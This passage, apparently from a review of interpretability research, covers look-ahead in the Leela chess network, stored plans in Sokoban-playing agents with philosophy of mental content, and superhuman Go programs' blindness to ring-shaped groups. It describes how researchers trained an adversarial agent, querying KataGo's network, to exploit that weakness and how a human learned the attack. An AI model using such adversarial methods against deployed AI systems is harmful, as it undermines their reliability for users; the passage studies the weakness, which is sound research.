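For each puzzle, Jenner's team made a second position by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose a change that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly affected the small network. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and used activation patching to copy in activations from the altered position, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the fall in the log odds of the winning move:

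log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's target, the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%. The altered square mattered most in early layers, as expected, because the two positions differ there. The first move's target mattered most in late layers, which is also expected because the network scores the move partly from its target.

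Information on the third move's square has to reach the first move's square to affect the choice, and one attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, often carries it there. The team set the weight in this head that links the two squares to zero. The log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

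Other heads have weights that follow the moves of one type of piece. By inspecting examples, the team found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360 heads in the network. They suspected these heads help work out what a piece would do after a future move. Testing this in the knight sacrifice would mean blocking the information that rook heads carry from h4 to every square except the rook's current one. The network could still represent that the rook can go to h4, but not what it would attack from there. The team ran this test on puzzles whose best line continues past the third move, and the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of them. Blocking the heads for other types of piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

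Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. It is *bilinear*, which means that it multiplies information from two squares together. Apart from a constant, it gives each square y the score

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h₁)

where h_y is the vector of square y, h₁ is the vector of the first move's target, and U and V are matrices that the probe learns. The square with the highest score is the prediction. After layer 12 it was correct in 92% of puzzles that the team had kept out of the probe's training, compared with 15% for a copy of Leela with random weights. A second probe of the same form predicts which square the piece will come from.

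The random copy shows that training produced most of what the probe finds. But the 92% accuracy applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and in which the reply is nearly forced, so it is weak evidence about ordinary positions. All the effects were weaker in puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares. In those puzzles, cutting the single link in layer 12 had less effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 weights.

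### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth. He sorted puzzles by which moves share a target square. The pattern formed by one of the player's moves, the reply and the player's next move turned out to matter a great deal:

| Pattern | What happens | Effect of patching the player's next target square |
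|---|---|---|
| AAC | The reply lands where the player has just moved, and the player continues elsewhere | Strong |
| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| ACC | The player's next move lands where the opponent has just moved | Weak |

The order was the same whether the three moves came at the start of the line or two moves later, but it held only partly for the seventh move. Probes were also less accurate for more distant moves, and for the seventh they did only slightly better than probes on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is close to Leela's limit.

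Probes could predict the target squares of the opponent's moves, yet patching those squares had no significant direct effect when the player's moves landed elsewhere. Jenner's team had found the same for the second move, the opponent's first reply, and suggested two explanations. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles for the patch to disturb it, or removing the opponent's best reply may have no effect because it does not make the player's first move any worse.

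Tree search compares several lines, but the original study examined only the best one. Cruz therefore found 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Disrupting the third-move square of one line often made the first move of the *other* line more probable, as expected if the network compares the two lines. The groups he reports contain only 36 to 111 puzzles each, and the effects are smaller than in the single-line tests.

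In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked more broadly at how rival moves arise in BT4, a stronger Leela network. They approximated all its layers with sparse features, using transcoders to replace the parts that process each square separately and a similar method to replace the attention heads. They then switched off active features one at a time, recorded how the probability of a chosen move changed, and traced which features affected which others.

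The two most probable moves in a position shared about 13 of their 100 most influential features on average, or 7% of the distinct features in the two lists. Random sets overlapped by 0.17%. Features also affected others in the same move's list more than those in the other move's list. This fits the idea that the network works on different moves in parallel, although some separation would occur simply because it scores each move on its own pair of squares.

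Lin's team also ran their method on the knight sacrifice from Jenner's study. Features for a rook attack were active on h4, and later features passed this information to g6, where the knight lands. Features for the black pawn's defence of g6 were also active, so the computation seems to include the opponent's capture after all. But the team chose this example by hand, and the sparse features only approximately reproduce the original layers.

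### Stored combinations or computed consequences

A sceptic can accept most of these results and still deny that Leela looks ahead. Leela learned from a vast number of positions in which search had already found the best move, so it may have stored common combinations. A stored pattern such as "sacrifice the knight on g6, then mate with the rook on h4" already includes the rook move, which is the third move counting the opponent's reply. Activations on h4 would therefore affect the choice of first move, and a probe could decode the rook move from them, even if the network never computed what a rook on h4 attacks.

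The probe's 92% accuracy and the dependence on particular patterns of squares are both consistent with this explanation. Cruz also found that the head in layer 12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head matters more when it doesn't, as one would expect if the heads were specialised pattern detectors. He accepts that his results cannot show whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

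Leela seems to work out the effect of a future move by applying general knowledge of how the piece moves to a square the piece has not reached. The strongest evidence against the idea that it stores whole combinations is the test on heads for particular pieces. A rook head relates a square to the squares a rook could reach from it, and the same head serves many different combinations. When the future move is a rook move, blocking the rook head matters, but blocking the heads for other pieces does not. The reuse of the head in layer 12 for later parts of a line also suggests that the components are general.

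A weaker version of the sceptic's view is still possible. Leela could have a library of short patterns that can be filled in with different pieces and squares, and could link two or three of them together. The disagreement is then partly about how freely the parts combine. On 85,000 checkmate puzzles, BT4 without search solved 99.6% of mates in one, 97.0% of mates in two, 89.0% in three, 77.6% in four and 70.7% in five. These results don't settle the disagreement, because a network would do worse on longer lines whether it relied on limited calculation or a limited library.

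A better test would use positions that keep the familiar pattern but change the outcome. In the knight sacrifice, for example, a distant black bishop guarding h4 would prevent the mate while leaving the rest of the pattern intact. A network that computes the consequences should no longer play the sacrifice, even if it has rarely encountered that defence. The altered positions in Jenner's study cannot show how often Leela would miss such a change, because the team kept only alterations to which it responded. Cruz suggests testing the network on chess with slightly different rules, for which it could not have stored any combinations.

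### Solutions that the final layers discard

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many positions in which Leela computes the winning line but does not play the winning move. For each layer of the same network, they removed the contributions of all later layers and let the policy output choose a move from what was left. The resulting players get stronger as more layers are kept, from an Elo rating of 351 at the input to 1,670 one layer before the end and 2,268 for the full network.

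Sandmann and colleagues call a chess puzzle "forgotten" if an intermediate layer chooses the correct move but the full network chooses another. Using filters like those of Jenner's team, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the full network solves. These are hard puzzles, so the ratio doesn't apply to ordinary play.

Among the puzzles with forgotten solutions, the winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% and starts with a check in 76.9%. The full network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%. However, when the researchers ran the network on the positions after each move, its value output gave the player a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the network's choice in 97.0% of cases.

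An intermediate layer might find such moves without looking ahead. In one example, early layers favored captures and a middle layer favored checks, and a simple bias toward checks would solve many of these puzzles. The researchers therefore repeated the look-ahead tests. The square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and a probe could predict that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

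They also cut the look-ahead link in layer 12 in forgotten puzzles where patching had indicated look-ahead and the correct move was still the top choice one layer before the end. The correct move lost its lead in 29.9% of these puzzles, so its lead there depended on the link. In the rest, other heads may have carried the information, or a cruder preference for the move may have been enough to keep it on top.

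To find out what displaces the solution, the researchers measured which concepts each layer's choices promote. For a concept c, such as Stockfish's score for king safety, they computed

Δc = Σ p(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)]

where p(m) is the layer's probability for move m and the sum runs over all legal moves. Suppose a sacrifice lowers king safety by 20 and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has Δc = −8. If a later layer gives them 0.2 and 0.8, Δc rises to +4. In Leela, the early and middle layers favoured attacking concepts, while the later ones gave increasing weight to the player's own safety.

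The researchers then steered layer 13 to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, and the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. They conclude that learned preferences for safe play, which work well in most positions, override the solution that look-ahead has found.

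The steering shows that caution is part of the cause. But with steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the separate set that no layer had solved. Puzzles reward aggression, so a more aggressive network will solve more of them whether or not it had already computed the answer. The 71.7% is therefore not the share of puzzles where look-ahead had found the answer and the final layers had suppressed it.

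Leela's network is trained to agree with search, and the quiet moves are mistakes even by that standard. When the researchers ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move on average. Such positions were probably too rare in training to correct the network's general tendency to choose safe moves.

Lin and colleagues traced a similar failure in BT4. White could give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture at 35.8%. Removing White's own pawn on g2, which has no role in the mate, raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn in place but switching off the feature that registers it raised the probability to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues attribute the mistake to an excessive weight on defence. The evidence comes from one position,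 and such failures are rare, since BT4 solves nearly every mate in one.

### A true state and a losing move

Suppose that some activations in the knight-sacrifice puzzle have the content "a rook on h4 will give mate". In a forgotten puzzle of this kind, that state would be true, but the network would still play a quiet move. Whether a state about an agent's own future move is a belief or an intention is a separate question, which arises more directly with Sokoban agents.

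This is a problem for any theory that bases content on the action taken on a single occasion. Ramsey identified the chicken's belief with its behaviour, so on his approach a network that plays the quiet move has no belief in the mate. Whyte's version can handle this case better, because it depends on what a state is *disposed* to cause. The state could get its truth condition from the many puzzles in which it leads to the winning move, and keep it when something prevents the state from producing that move.

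But Whyte also has to explain the failure, since he holds that actions succeed when all the beliefs behind them are true. He could say that the late layers contain a false belief, perhaps that the sacrifice is too dangerous. The steering results fit this explanation, but they fit equally well if the late layers add a desire for safety that competes with the desire to win. The same ambiguity arose with the CoinRun agent. Leela's training supports the false-belief explanation over the competing-desire one, because it rewarded moves that search preferred and did not reward safety itself.

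It is also possible that no state in the network is false. The late layers may just combine attack and defence in proportions that work well on average but badly in this case. The failure would then resemble Brandom's locked cupboard, except that the obstacle is inside the agent. Attributing to Leela a belief that there is no such obstacle would be even less plausible than in the cupboard example, since nothing suggests that Leela represents how its own final layers work.

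A theory of this kind must also specify how much a state has to contribute to an action. In one forgotten puzzle, the correct move had a final probability of 5.8%, and cutting the link in layer 12 lowered it to 1.0%. If the network always plays its most probable move, the link makes no difference to its play in that position. If it samples moves according to their probabilities, the link makes the correct move almost six times as likely. In the full engine, these probabilities guide which moves the tree search explores, and with enough search the engine recovers forgotten puzzles. Whether the same activations help the network win can therefore depend on how its moves are chosen.

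A bad move is weak evidence of a false internal state, because at least some of Leela's forgotten puzzles seem to involve a correct state that later layers did not use. The tests on the Hex agent had left this possibility open.

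## Plans in agents that play Sokoban

Researchers have found states that look like stored plans in agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game. These agents' activations carry over from step to step, so an agent could store a plan and follow it over many moves. A chess network without search computes each move in a single pass and keeps no activations for the next one.

### Pushes that the player cannot undo

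In Sokoban, the player walks around a warehouse and has to push every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square forward. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck permanently. The standard research levels have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares. The agent earns one point for putting a box on a target and ten for solving the level, and receives a small penalty for each step.

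Short-sighted play can lose a level under these rules. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target earns a point immediately, but the box may then block a corridor that another box needs. If it does, the level can no longer be solved, although the reward doesn't reflect this yet.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained an agent on Sokoban by reward alone, without a world model or tree search. Its network, the DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), keeps its memory in grids that match the squares of the board. The version that most later studies use has three layers and runs through them three times, called ticks, before each action. The memory passes from tick to tick and from one action to the next, so the network can continue a computation it began several moves earlier.

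After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set, while an agent with a built-in procedure for simulating future moves solved 84%. The DRC's performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes, although it had trained on levels with four.

Guez and colleagues then made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This gave the agents more time to compute without changing the board, and their success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. A simpler network with memory but no grid did not benefit.

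"An Investigation of Model-Free Planning" (Guez et al., 2019) took what it called a behaviourist approach. It counted an agent as planning if the agent generalised well, learned from little data and made use of extra thinking time, whatever happened inside the network. But a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so later researchers looked for plans inside the network.

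### Reading a plan square by square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on a DRC to predict two facts about each square of the board:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square

The answer to either question can also be "never". The correct answers come from what the agent did in the rest of the level.

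The smallest probes read only the 32 activations that one layer keeps for one square. They predicted both facts far better than probes of the raw input did, but this is a weak test, because one square of the input shows only what is on it, such as a wall or a box. A stronger test was to add the eight surrounding squares. This greatly helped the probes of the input but hardly helped the probes of the network, because the network had already brought the relevant information together at the square it concerns.

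The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, tend to form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gives it 15 ticks, and decoded the plan after each tick. On average over 1,000 levels, the arrows matched the agent's later behaviour increasingly closely as the ticks passed.

In some levels, the routes grew forward from a box and backward from a target at the same time. In one level, the decoded plan was at first to push a box down a short corridor to a target. The box would have blocked the corridor, and the agent could not have reached the side it needed to push from. Over the next few ticks, the plan changed to a longer route that worked. Bush and colleagues take such cases as signs that the agent evaluates its plans. They built these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so the examples show that such revisions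 occur but not how often.

### Making the agent take the long way round

To test whether the agent uses the decoded plan, Bush's team built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They steered the network by adding the probe's vector for "never" at squares on the short route, and its vector for the long route's first move at the square where that route begins. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. The team used 200 levels of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals, and compared the results with steering by random vectors of similar size.

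| Route changed | Directions used | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | From the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's own path | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's path | From the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's path | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often, though their success varied widely between sets. Disturbing the short route in almost any way may sometimes make the agent try the other route. The probe's directions still did much better in every layer.

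A recent attempt to rediscover these results gives them some further support. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it forms plans. The teams had no access to the original findings or the web. Their reports recovered 8.33 of 11 findings on average, but not the finding that plans grow from both ends. The check is not fully independent, because Chung worked on both studies and the language models behind the research agents may have seen the earlier paper in training.

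### Probes that predict and probes that control

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, gave similar probes a harder test. They trained their own DRC and used difficult standard levels instead of handmade ones. At many moments, they edited the activations to change a probe's output and checked whether the agent's action changed to match.

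| What the probe predicts | F1 score for prediction | Average causal effect | Best-case causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push from a square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next move from a square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average column counts every alternative answer separately. For box pushes, the best-case column counts a success if the agent follows an edit to any of the three other directions. The columns differ widely partly because the agent often doesn't follow edits that would make the level unsolvable, such as pushing a box against a wall when its target is elsewhere.

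The probe for the next box is more accurate than the probe for the agent's direction, but has slightly less effect on behaviour. Ranking probes by accuracy would therefore be a poor guide to which states affect behaviour most. Only the box-push probe is both accurate and has a strong effect on behaviour. It predicts at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happen.

The 7.1% for the agent's own movements is far below the rates above 90% in Bush's experiment, but the two experiments used different interventions. Bush's team edited whole routes, repeated most of the edits at every step, and used levels where both routes led to a solution. Taufeeque's team changed single steps in positions where the alternatives were often bad. When the team stopped intervening, the agent usually worked out a better plan and followed that instead.

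The 2024 study also suggests why extra thinking time helps. In levels that the agent solved only when given six thinking steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without them. Trained agents also sometimes make time to think by walking in a circle without touching a box, even though they get a penalty for each step. The decoded plan is worse than usual when a circle begins, with an F1 score of 51 against 68 at comparable moments, and it improves 60% faster during the circle. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles.

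### Channels that store the route

A probe combines many activations, and some of them may only accompany the state that drives the behaviour. Suppose one channel causes a push to the right and a second merely rises whenever the first does. A probe with a weight of 0.6 on the first and 0.8 on the second could predict the push very well. But moving the activations one unit in the probe's direction would raise the first channel by only 0.6, while raising the second, which doesn't cause the push, by 0.8.

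In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the DRC's memory instead of using probes. They found 20 that store future box pushes, each for one direction. If a "right" channel is highly active at a square, the agent will push a box right when it gets there. Ten more channels do the same for the agent's own steps, and 29 combine several directions. They call all 59 "path channels".

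Erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing that of the same number of path channels, chosen at random, reduced it by 41.3%. The path channels therefore hold most of what the agent needs to remember.

Editing the channels directly changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases for box pushes and 53.2% for the agent's own steps. Using probes, the figures were 82.5% and 20.7% at best. Taufeeque's team conclude that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation". The results for the agent's steps fit this conclusion well, but the difference for box pushes is within the margins of error. The agent-direction probe did poorly because it had found a poor direction for controlling the state that guides the agent's steps, not because the network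 lacked such a state.

Some path channels store pushes for about the next ten steps, and others, the long-term channels, store later pushes. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first has happened.

### How a route forms on a small board

The network builds these routes with small grids of weights, or kernels, that let each square's activations affect the squares next to it. A kernel that extends a route to the right activates the "right" channel one square further along. Others extend routes backward from the target, and a weaker set makes routes turn corners.

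The 2025 study illustrates the process with a board that has two equally good routes from a box to a target. In a simplified version, the board has three columns, A to C, and three rows, numbered 1 to 3 from the top. The box is on A1 and the target is on C3. The agent can reach any side of the box.

| Stage | Down, then right | Right, then down |
|---|---|---|
| First marks beside the box and target | Down from A1, right from B3 | Right from A1, down from C2 |
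| Added by extending each mark one square | Down from A2, right from A3 | Right from B1, down from C1 |
| After the routes compete | All four pushes remain | The pushes fade |

After the second stage, both routes are complete. A box that goes down from A2 arrives at A3, where "right" is already active. But two incompatible pushes are now active at A1. The short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square. Each channel also reinforces itself, and the "down" channel does so slightly more strongly than the "right" channel.

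An example with invented numbers shows how this breaks a tie. Both pushes start at 0.5. In each round, "down" becomes 2.2 times its old value minus the old value of "right", and "right" becomes 2 times its old value minus the old value of "down". The pair goes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.5), then (0.82, 0.4), then about (1.40, −0.02). "Right" is now negative, and the extension kernels can pass that negative value along the rest of its route. When Taufeeque's team cut the inhibiting connections in the real network, both routes stayed active.

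If there is a wall on C1, the network creates a negative value there in the "right" channel, and the kernels carry it back through B1 to A1. The route to the right disappears before the agent has moved. When the researchers forced the value at such a wall to be positive on a larger board, the network stored a route through the wall.

Whether this counts as search still depends on how search is defined. In 2024, Taufeeque's team looked for a stored value for each competing plan and found none, so they doubted, with low confidence, that the network searches. The later work shows that the network holds rival routes and chooses between them, but the choice depends on which route connects first and most strongly, not on an estimate of its length. When the researchers started the network with a 13-square route and a 7-square route, each missing two squares, it completed and chose the longer one.

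The same kinds of channels and kernels appear in four other networks with different starting weights. The analysis does not yet explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving an apparently irrelevant obstacle sometimes changes its plan.

### A prediction or an intention

Suppose the network stores "right from A3" but no box is ever pushed right from A3. The stored push was false if it was a prediction, but unfulfilled rather than false if it was an intention.

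*Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) begins with a grocery list, an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A shopper could use the same list as instructions for what to buy or as a record of what is already in the basket. If the list and the basket differ, the shopper has made a mistake in the first case, and the list is wrong in the second. Both uses involve the same condition, that the basket holds these groceries. This fits Papineau's view in *Teleosemantics* that all representations divide the possibilities into those that match them and those that don't. Intentions differ from predictions in that the world is supposed to fit an intention, while a prediction is supposed to fit the world.

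According to Ruth Millikan, whether a state is descriptive or directive depends on the jobs of the parts that produce and use it. *Millikan’s teleosemantic machinery* explains that a state is descriptive if the producer's job is to make it match the facts so that the user can do its own task, and directive if the user's job is to make the facts match the state. Millikan thinks the most primitive mental representations are both, and calls them pushmi-pullyu representations.

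The DRC's stored pushes have a directive use, because some channels extract the next action from the stored route. They may also have a descriptive use. Taufeeque's team think the network probably computes its value estimate by counting the active squares in the path channels, in which case the estimate relies on the route as information about how much work remains. This is a conjecture, however, and the value estimate does not choose the agent's actions.

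Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that the category may be too broad because, combined with the core claims of theories like Millikan's, it implies that all representations are both descriptive and directive. If so, calling a stored push a pushmi-pullyu representation doesn't distinguish it from any other representation. It is more useful to ask which parts of the DRC use the push, and for what.

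The claim that the agent has directive representations also needs support. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, asks what makes a state that shapes a system's behaviour a representation. In the DRC, editing the channels that pass on the next action changes what the agent does in 99.7% of cases, but those channels might only trigger the action without representing it. A path channel is a better candidate for a representation, because it stores a push for a particular square, often for dozens of steps, and the network can still revise it during that time.

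Some decoded pushes may be neither predictions nor intentions. Bush and colleagues found many mistakes in the decoded plans, and the agent later corrected nearly all of them. They suspect that these are often routes the network considers before reaching its final plan. A person who considers driving through the town centre and then takes the ring road has not made a false prediction or failed to carry out an intention.

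### A state that helps to make itself true

Success semantics gives a different truth condition from either reading. If success means solving the level, pushing a box right from A3 succeeds only if the push leads towards a solution. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on the layout of the board, and the agent can make the push even when it doesn't hold.

| What happens | As a prediction | As an intention | Under success semantics |
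|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes the push, and it leads to a solution | True | Fulfilled | True |
| The agent makes the push, and the box gets stuck | True | Fulfilled | False |
| The agent drops a workable push for another route | False | Unfulfilled | True |
| The stored push runs into a wall | False | Unfulfilled | False |

The second row shows why a probe's accuracy cannot establish whether the state is true in this sense. Bush's labels record what the agent went on to do, so decoding a disastrous push counts as correct if the agent went on to make it.

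Reading a stored push as a prediction has a weakness here. If storing a push reliably causes the agent to make it, "the agent will make this push" is nearly always true, whether the agent then wins or loses. Its truth therefore cannot explain why some of those pushes succeed and others fail, although Papineau and Whyte want truth to explain success. The layout of the board can explain the difference, because it determines whether a push leads towards a solution. But the content "this push leads towards a solution" is close to the merely instrumental kind that González de Prado Salas doubted could yield contents about ordinary facts.

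A stored push might still work as a prediction for another action. Suppose box 1 is on A3 and the network has stored "right from A3" for it. The agent now pushes box 2 down column A, on a route that needs A3 to be empty. That action succeeds only if the agent moves box 1 out of the way. If the stored push for box 1 helps to cause the action with box 2, success semantics can give the stored push content about the agent's own future behaviour, which can be false.

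Bush's team found levels where the decoded plan for one box conflicted with the plan for another and then changed, as one would expect if the network used the stored pushes for one box to plan the route of the other. But both plans also depend on the same board, which could explain the change. A better test would be to edit only the stored push for one box, leave the board as it is, and see whether the network reroutes the other box.

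## Cyclic groups in Go: errors of superhuman agents

Some of the strongest Go programs badly misjudge whether the opponent can capture a group of stones that forms a large ring, even in positions where a person who has played for a few months might see the danger. Whether the opponent can capture the group is a fact about the board, whereas much of what a Sokoban agent stores concerns its own future moves, which makes it hard to say when a stored state is false. Because people can reproduce the Go programs' mistake at will, it is a good case for asking whether a network contains a false state or just lacks a state for whether the group can be captured.

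### Liberties, life and rings of stones

Players take turns placing black and white stones on the points where the board's lines cross. Stones never move, but a player can capture the opponent's stones by filling their liberties, which are the empty points directly above, below, left and right of them. A lone black stone in the middle of the board has four liberties. If White has stones to its left, above it and to its right, White can capture it by playing on the point below, its last liberty. If Black plays there first, the two black stones form a group, which White can capture only as a whole. The group's three liberties are the points left of, right of and below the new stone.

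An empty point that touches two stones of the same group counts as one liberty, as *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) states when defining its network's inputs. Counting it twice would make the group look safer than it is.

A black group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe. White would have to fill both eyes to capture it, but a white stone in either one would have no liberties. A group that lacks two eyes and cannot escape will die unless it first captures some of the stones around it. This often leads to a race whose outcome depends on which side has more liberties.

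A cyclic group is one whose stones form a closed loop, usually with enemy stones inside. Like any other group, it needs two eyes, a way out, or enough liberties to win a capturing race. Large loops are rare in ordinary play, so a network that learns from self-play trains on few examples of one in danger.

### An opponent trained against one frozen program

KataGo, whose evaluations of stone shapes Zhou and colleagues examined, learns by a version of AlphaZero's method with several additions. Its developer, David Wu, describes them in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). One is an output that predicts which player will own each point when the game ends. Others include inputs based on the rules of Go and layers that summarise each channel over the whole board.

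Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversarial agent to beat one fixed version of KataGo. Their method resembled AlphaZero's, except that the adversary played against KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own turns. During its tree search, the adversary used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies. For this, they needed to run the network on chosen positions, but did not need access to its weights. Because the adversary began with random weights, it first played earlier, weaker versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally opponents that used more and more search.

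The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained another adversary, which found a different weakness. The new adversary builds a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it.

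The table shows how often this second adversary beat KataGo without the hand-written rule. A visit is one line of play that tree search simulates before a move.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that 4,096 visits already make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware. The last two percentages come from 50 games each, so they are accurate only to within about 12 points, but other tests confirmed that more search makes KataGo harder to beat.

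Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet the adversary plays Go so poorly that a novice on the research team beat it. Its wins against KataGo therefore come from a specific weakness in KataGo, not from general skill.

Other programs share this weakness. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, without further training and still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves. These win rates are low, but an ordinary novice would have almost no chance of winning even one such game.

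A member of the team also learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023), a post from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, names the amateur player Kellin Pelrine as the person who beat KataGo. Without help from a computer, the team's player won 14 of 15 games against a custom version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on a popular Go server. The attack worked even when the program started with nine extra stones on the board. It also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. The weakness cannot depend on one exact sequence of moves, because people can exploit it in so many different games.

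### High confidence until the capture

In most of the games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game. It then collapsed, often one move before the adversary captured the ring.

In one game the team analysed in detail, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before the tenth move. The adversary began building its inner group at move 20 and started to surround the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin, but it played elsewhere and the ring could no longer be saved.

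More search corrects some of these errors, but not all. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, using about 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. They also took five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million visits per move. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five. If a simulated line ends before the capture, the search result includes the network's mistaken estimate of the line's last position.

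The games that KataGo won are not good evidence that it had registered the danger. In each of ten such games, the adversary built a complete or nearly complete ring. In four of them, the adversary passed up an available capture. In the other six, KataGo broke through the stones around the ring, but its moves also made sense as routine ways to finish a game with a large lead. An early version of KataGo often survived one form of attack, but Wang and colleagues suspect that this was because it made many defensive moves whether it needed them or not, and some of them happened to save the group.

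### One stone that changes the evaluation

To find out what KataGo's network responds to, Wang and colleagues built pairs of nearly identical positions. They left the ring closed in one position and broke it in the other by moving a stone or changing the colour of one or two stones. They chose changes that did not affect the best next moves, the liberty counts or the fate of any group. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

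The team then compared the network's activations on the two positions, layer by layer. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly across the whole board, while earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. The same channels stood out when the team kept the position fixed and compared this version of KataGo with a later one trained on ring positions. As a control, the team made a small change to a position where the ring was already broken, and these channels did not stand out.

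These channels might detect rings, or they might register which side is winning. The difference covers the whole board, which fits an evaluation of the game better than a marker for one group. It was also weaker in a pair of positions where the ring was safe anyway. If the channels register who is winning, they change because the network's evaluation changes, so they don't explain why it changes.

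The error probably originates in a layer before layer 26. The version trained on ring positions differed little from the older one up to around layer 11, then gradually diverged. The difference became pronounced at around layer 16 and especially at layers 21 and 22. Wang and colleagues accept that the channels in layer 26 may not be the root cause. They examined only a few pairs of positions and did not edit the channels, so the study doesn't establish that KataGo's choice of move depends on those channels.

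### How a network might count the same liberties twice

Wang and colleagues report Wu's hypothesis about the cause of the error. In a convolutional network such as KataGo's, most information travels across the board from one point to its neighbours, a little further with each layer. Wu suggests that information about liberties travels round the ring and that the network cannot detect when this information returns to a point it has already passed. The network would then count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the group as very safe.

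This could happen in a hypothetical network that counts liberties by passing numbers between adjacent stones. Suppose four stones, A, B, C and D, have one liberty each, so the group has four. At every layer, the network passes a count from each stone to each of its neighbours. This count is the stone's own liberty plus the last count it received from the neighbour on its other side. The total at A is its own liberty plus the counts it receives. In a line, A receives counts only from B. In a ring, D is also next to A, so A receives counts from both directions.

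| Layers so far | A's total in a line | A's total in a ring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 10 | 4 | 21 |

In the line, the total reaches the correct value of 4 and stays there. In the ring, C's liberty reaches A through both B and D after two layers, so A's total includes it twice. After four layers, A's own liberty returns to A from both sides. The total keeps rising, although the group has only four liberties.

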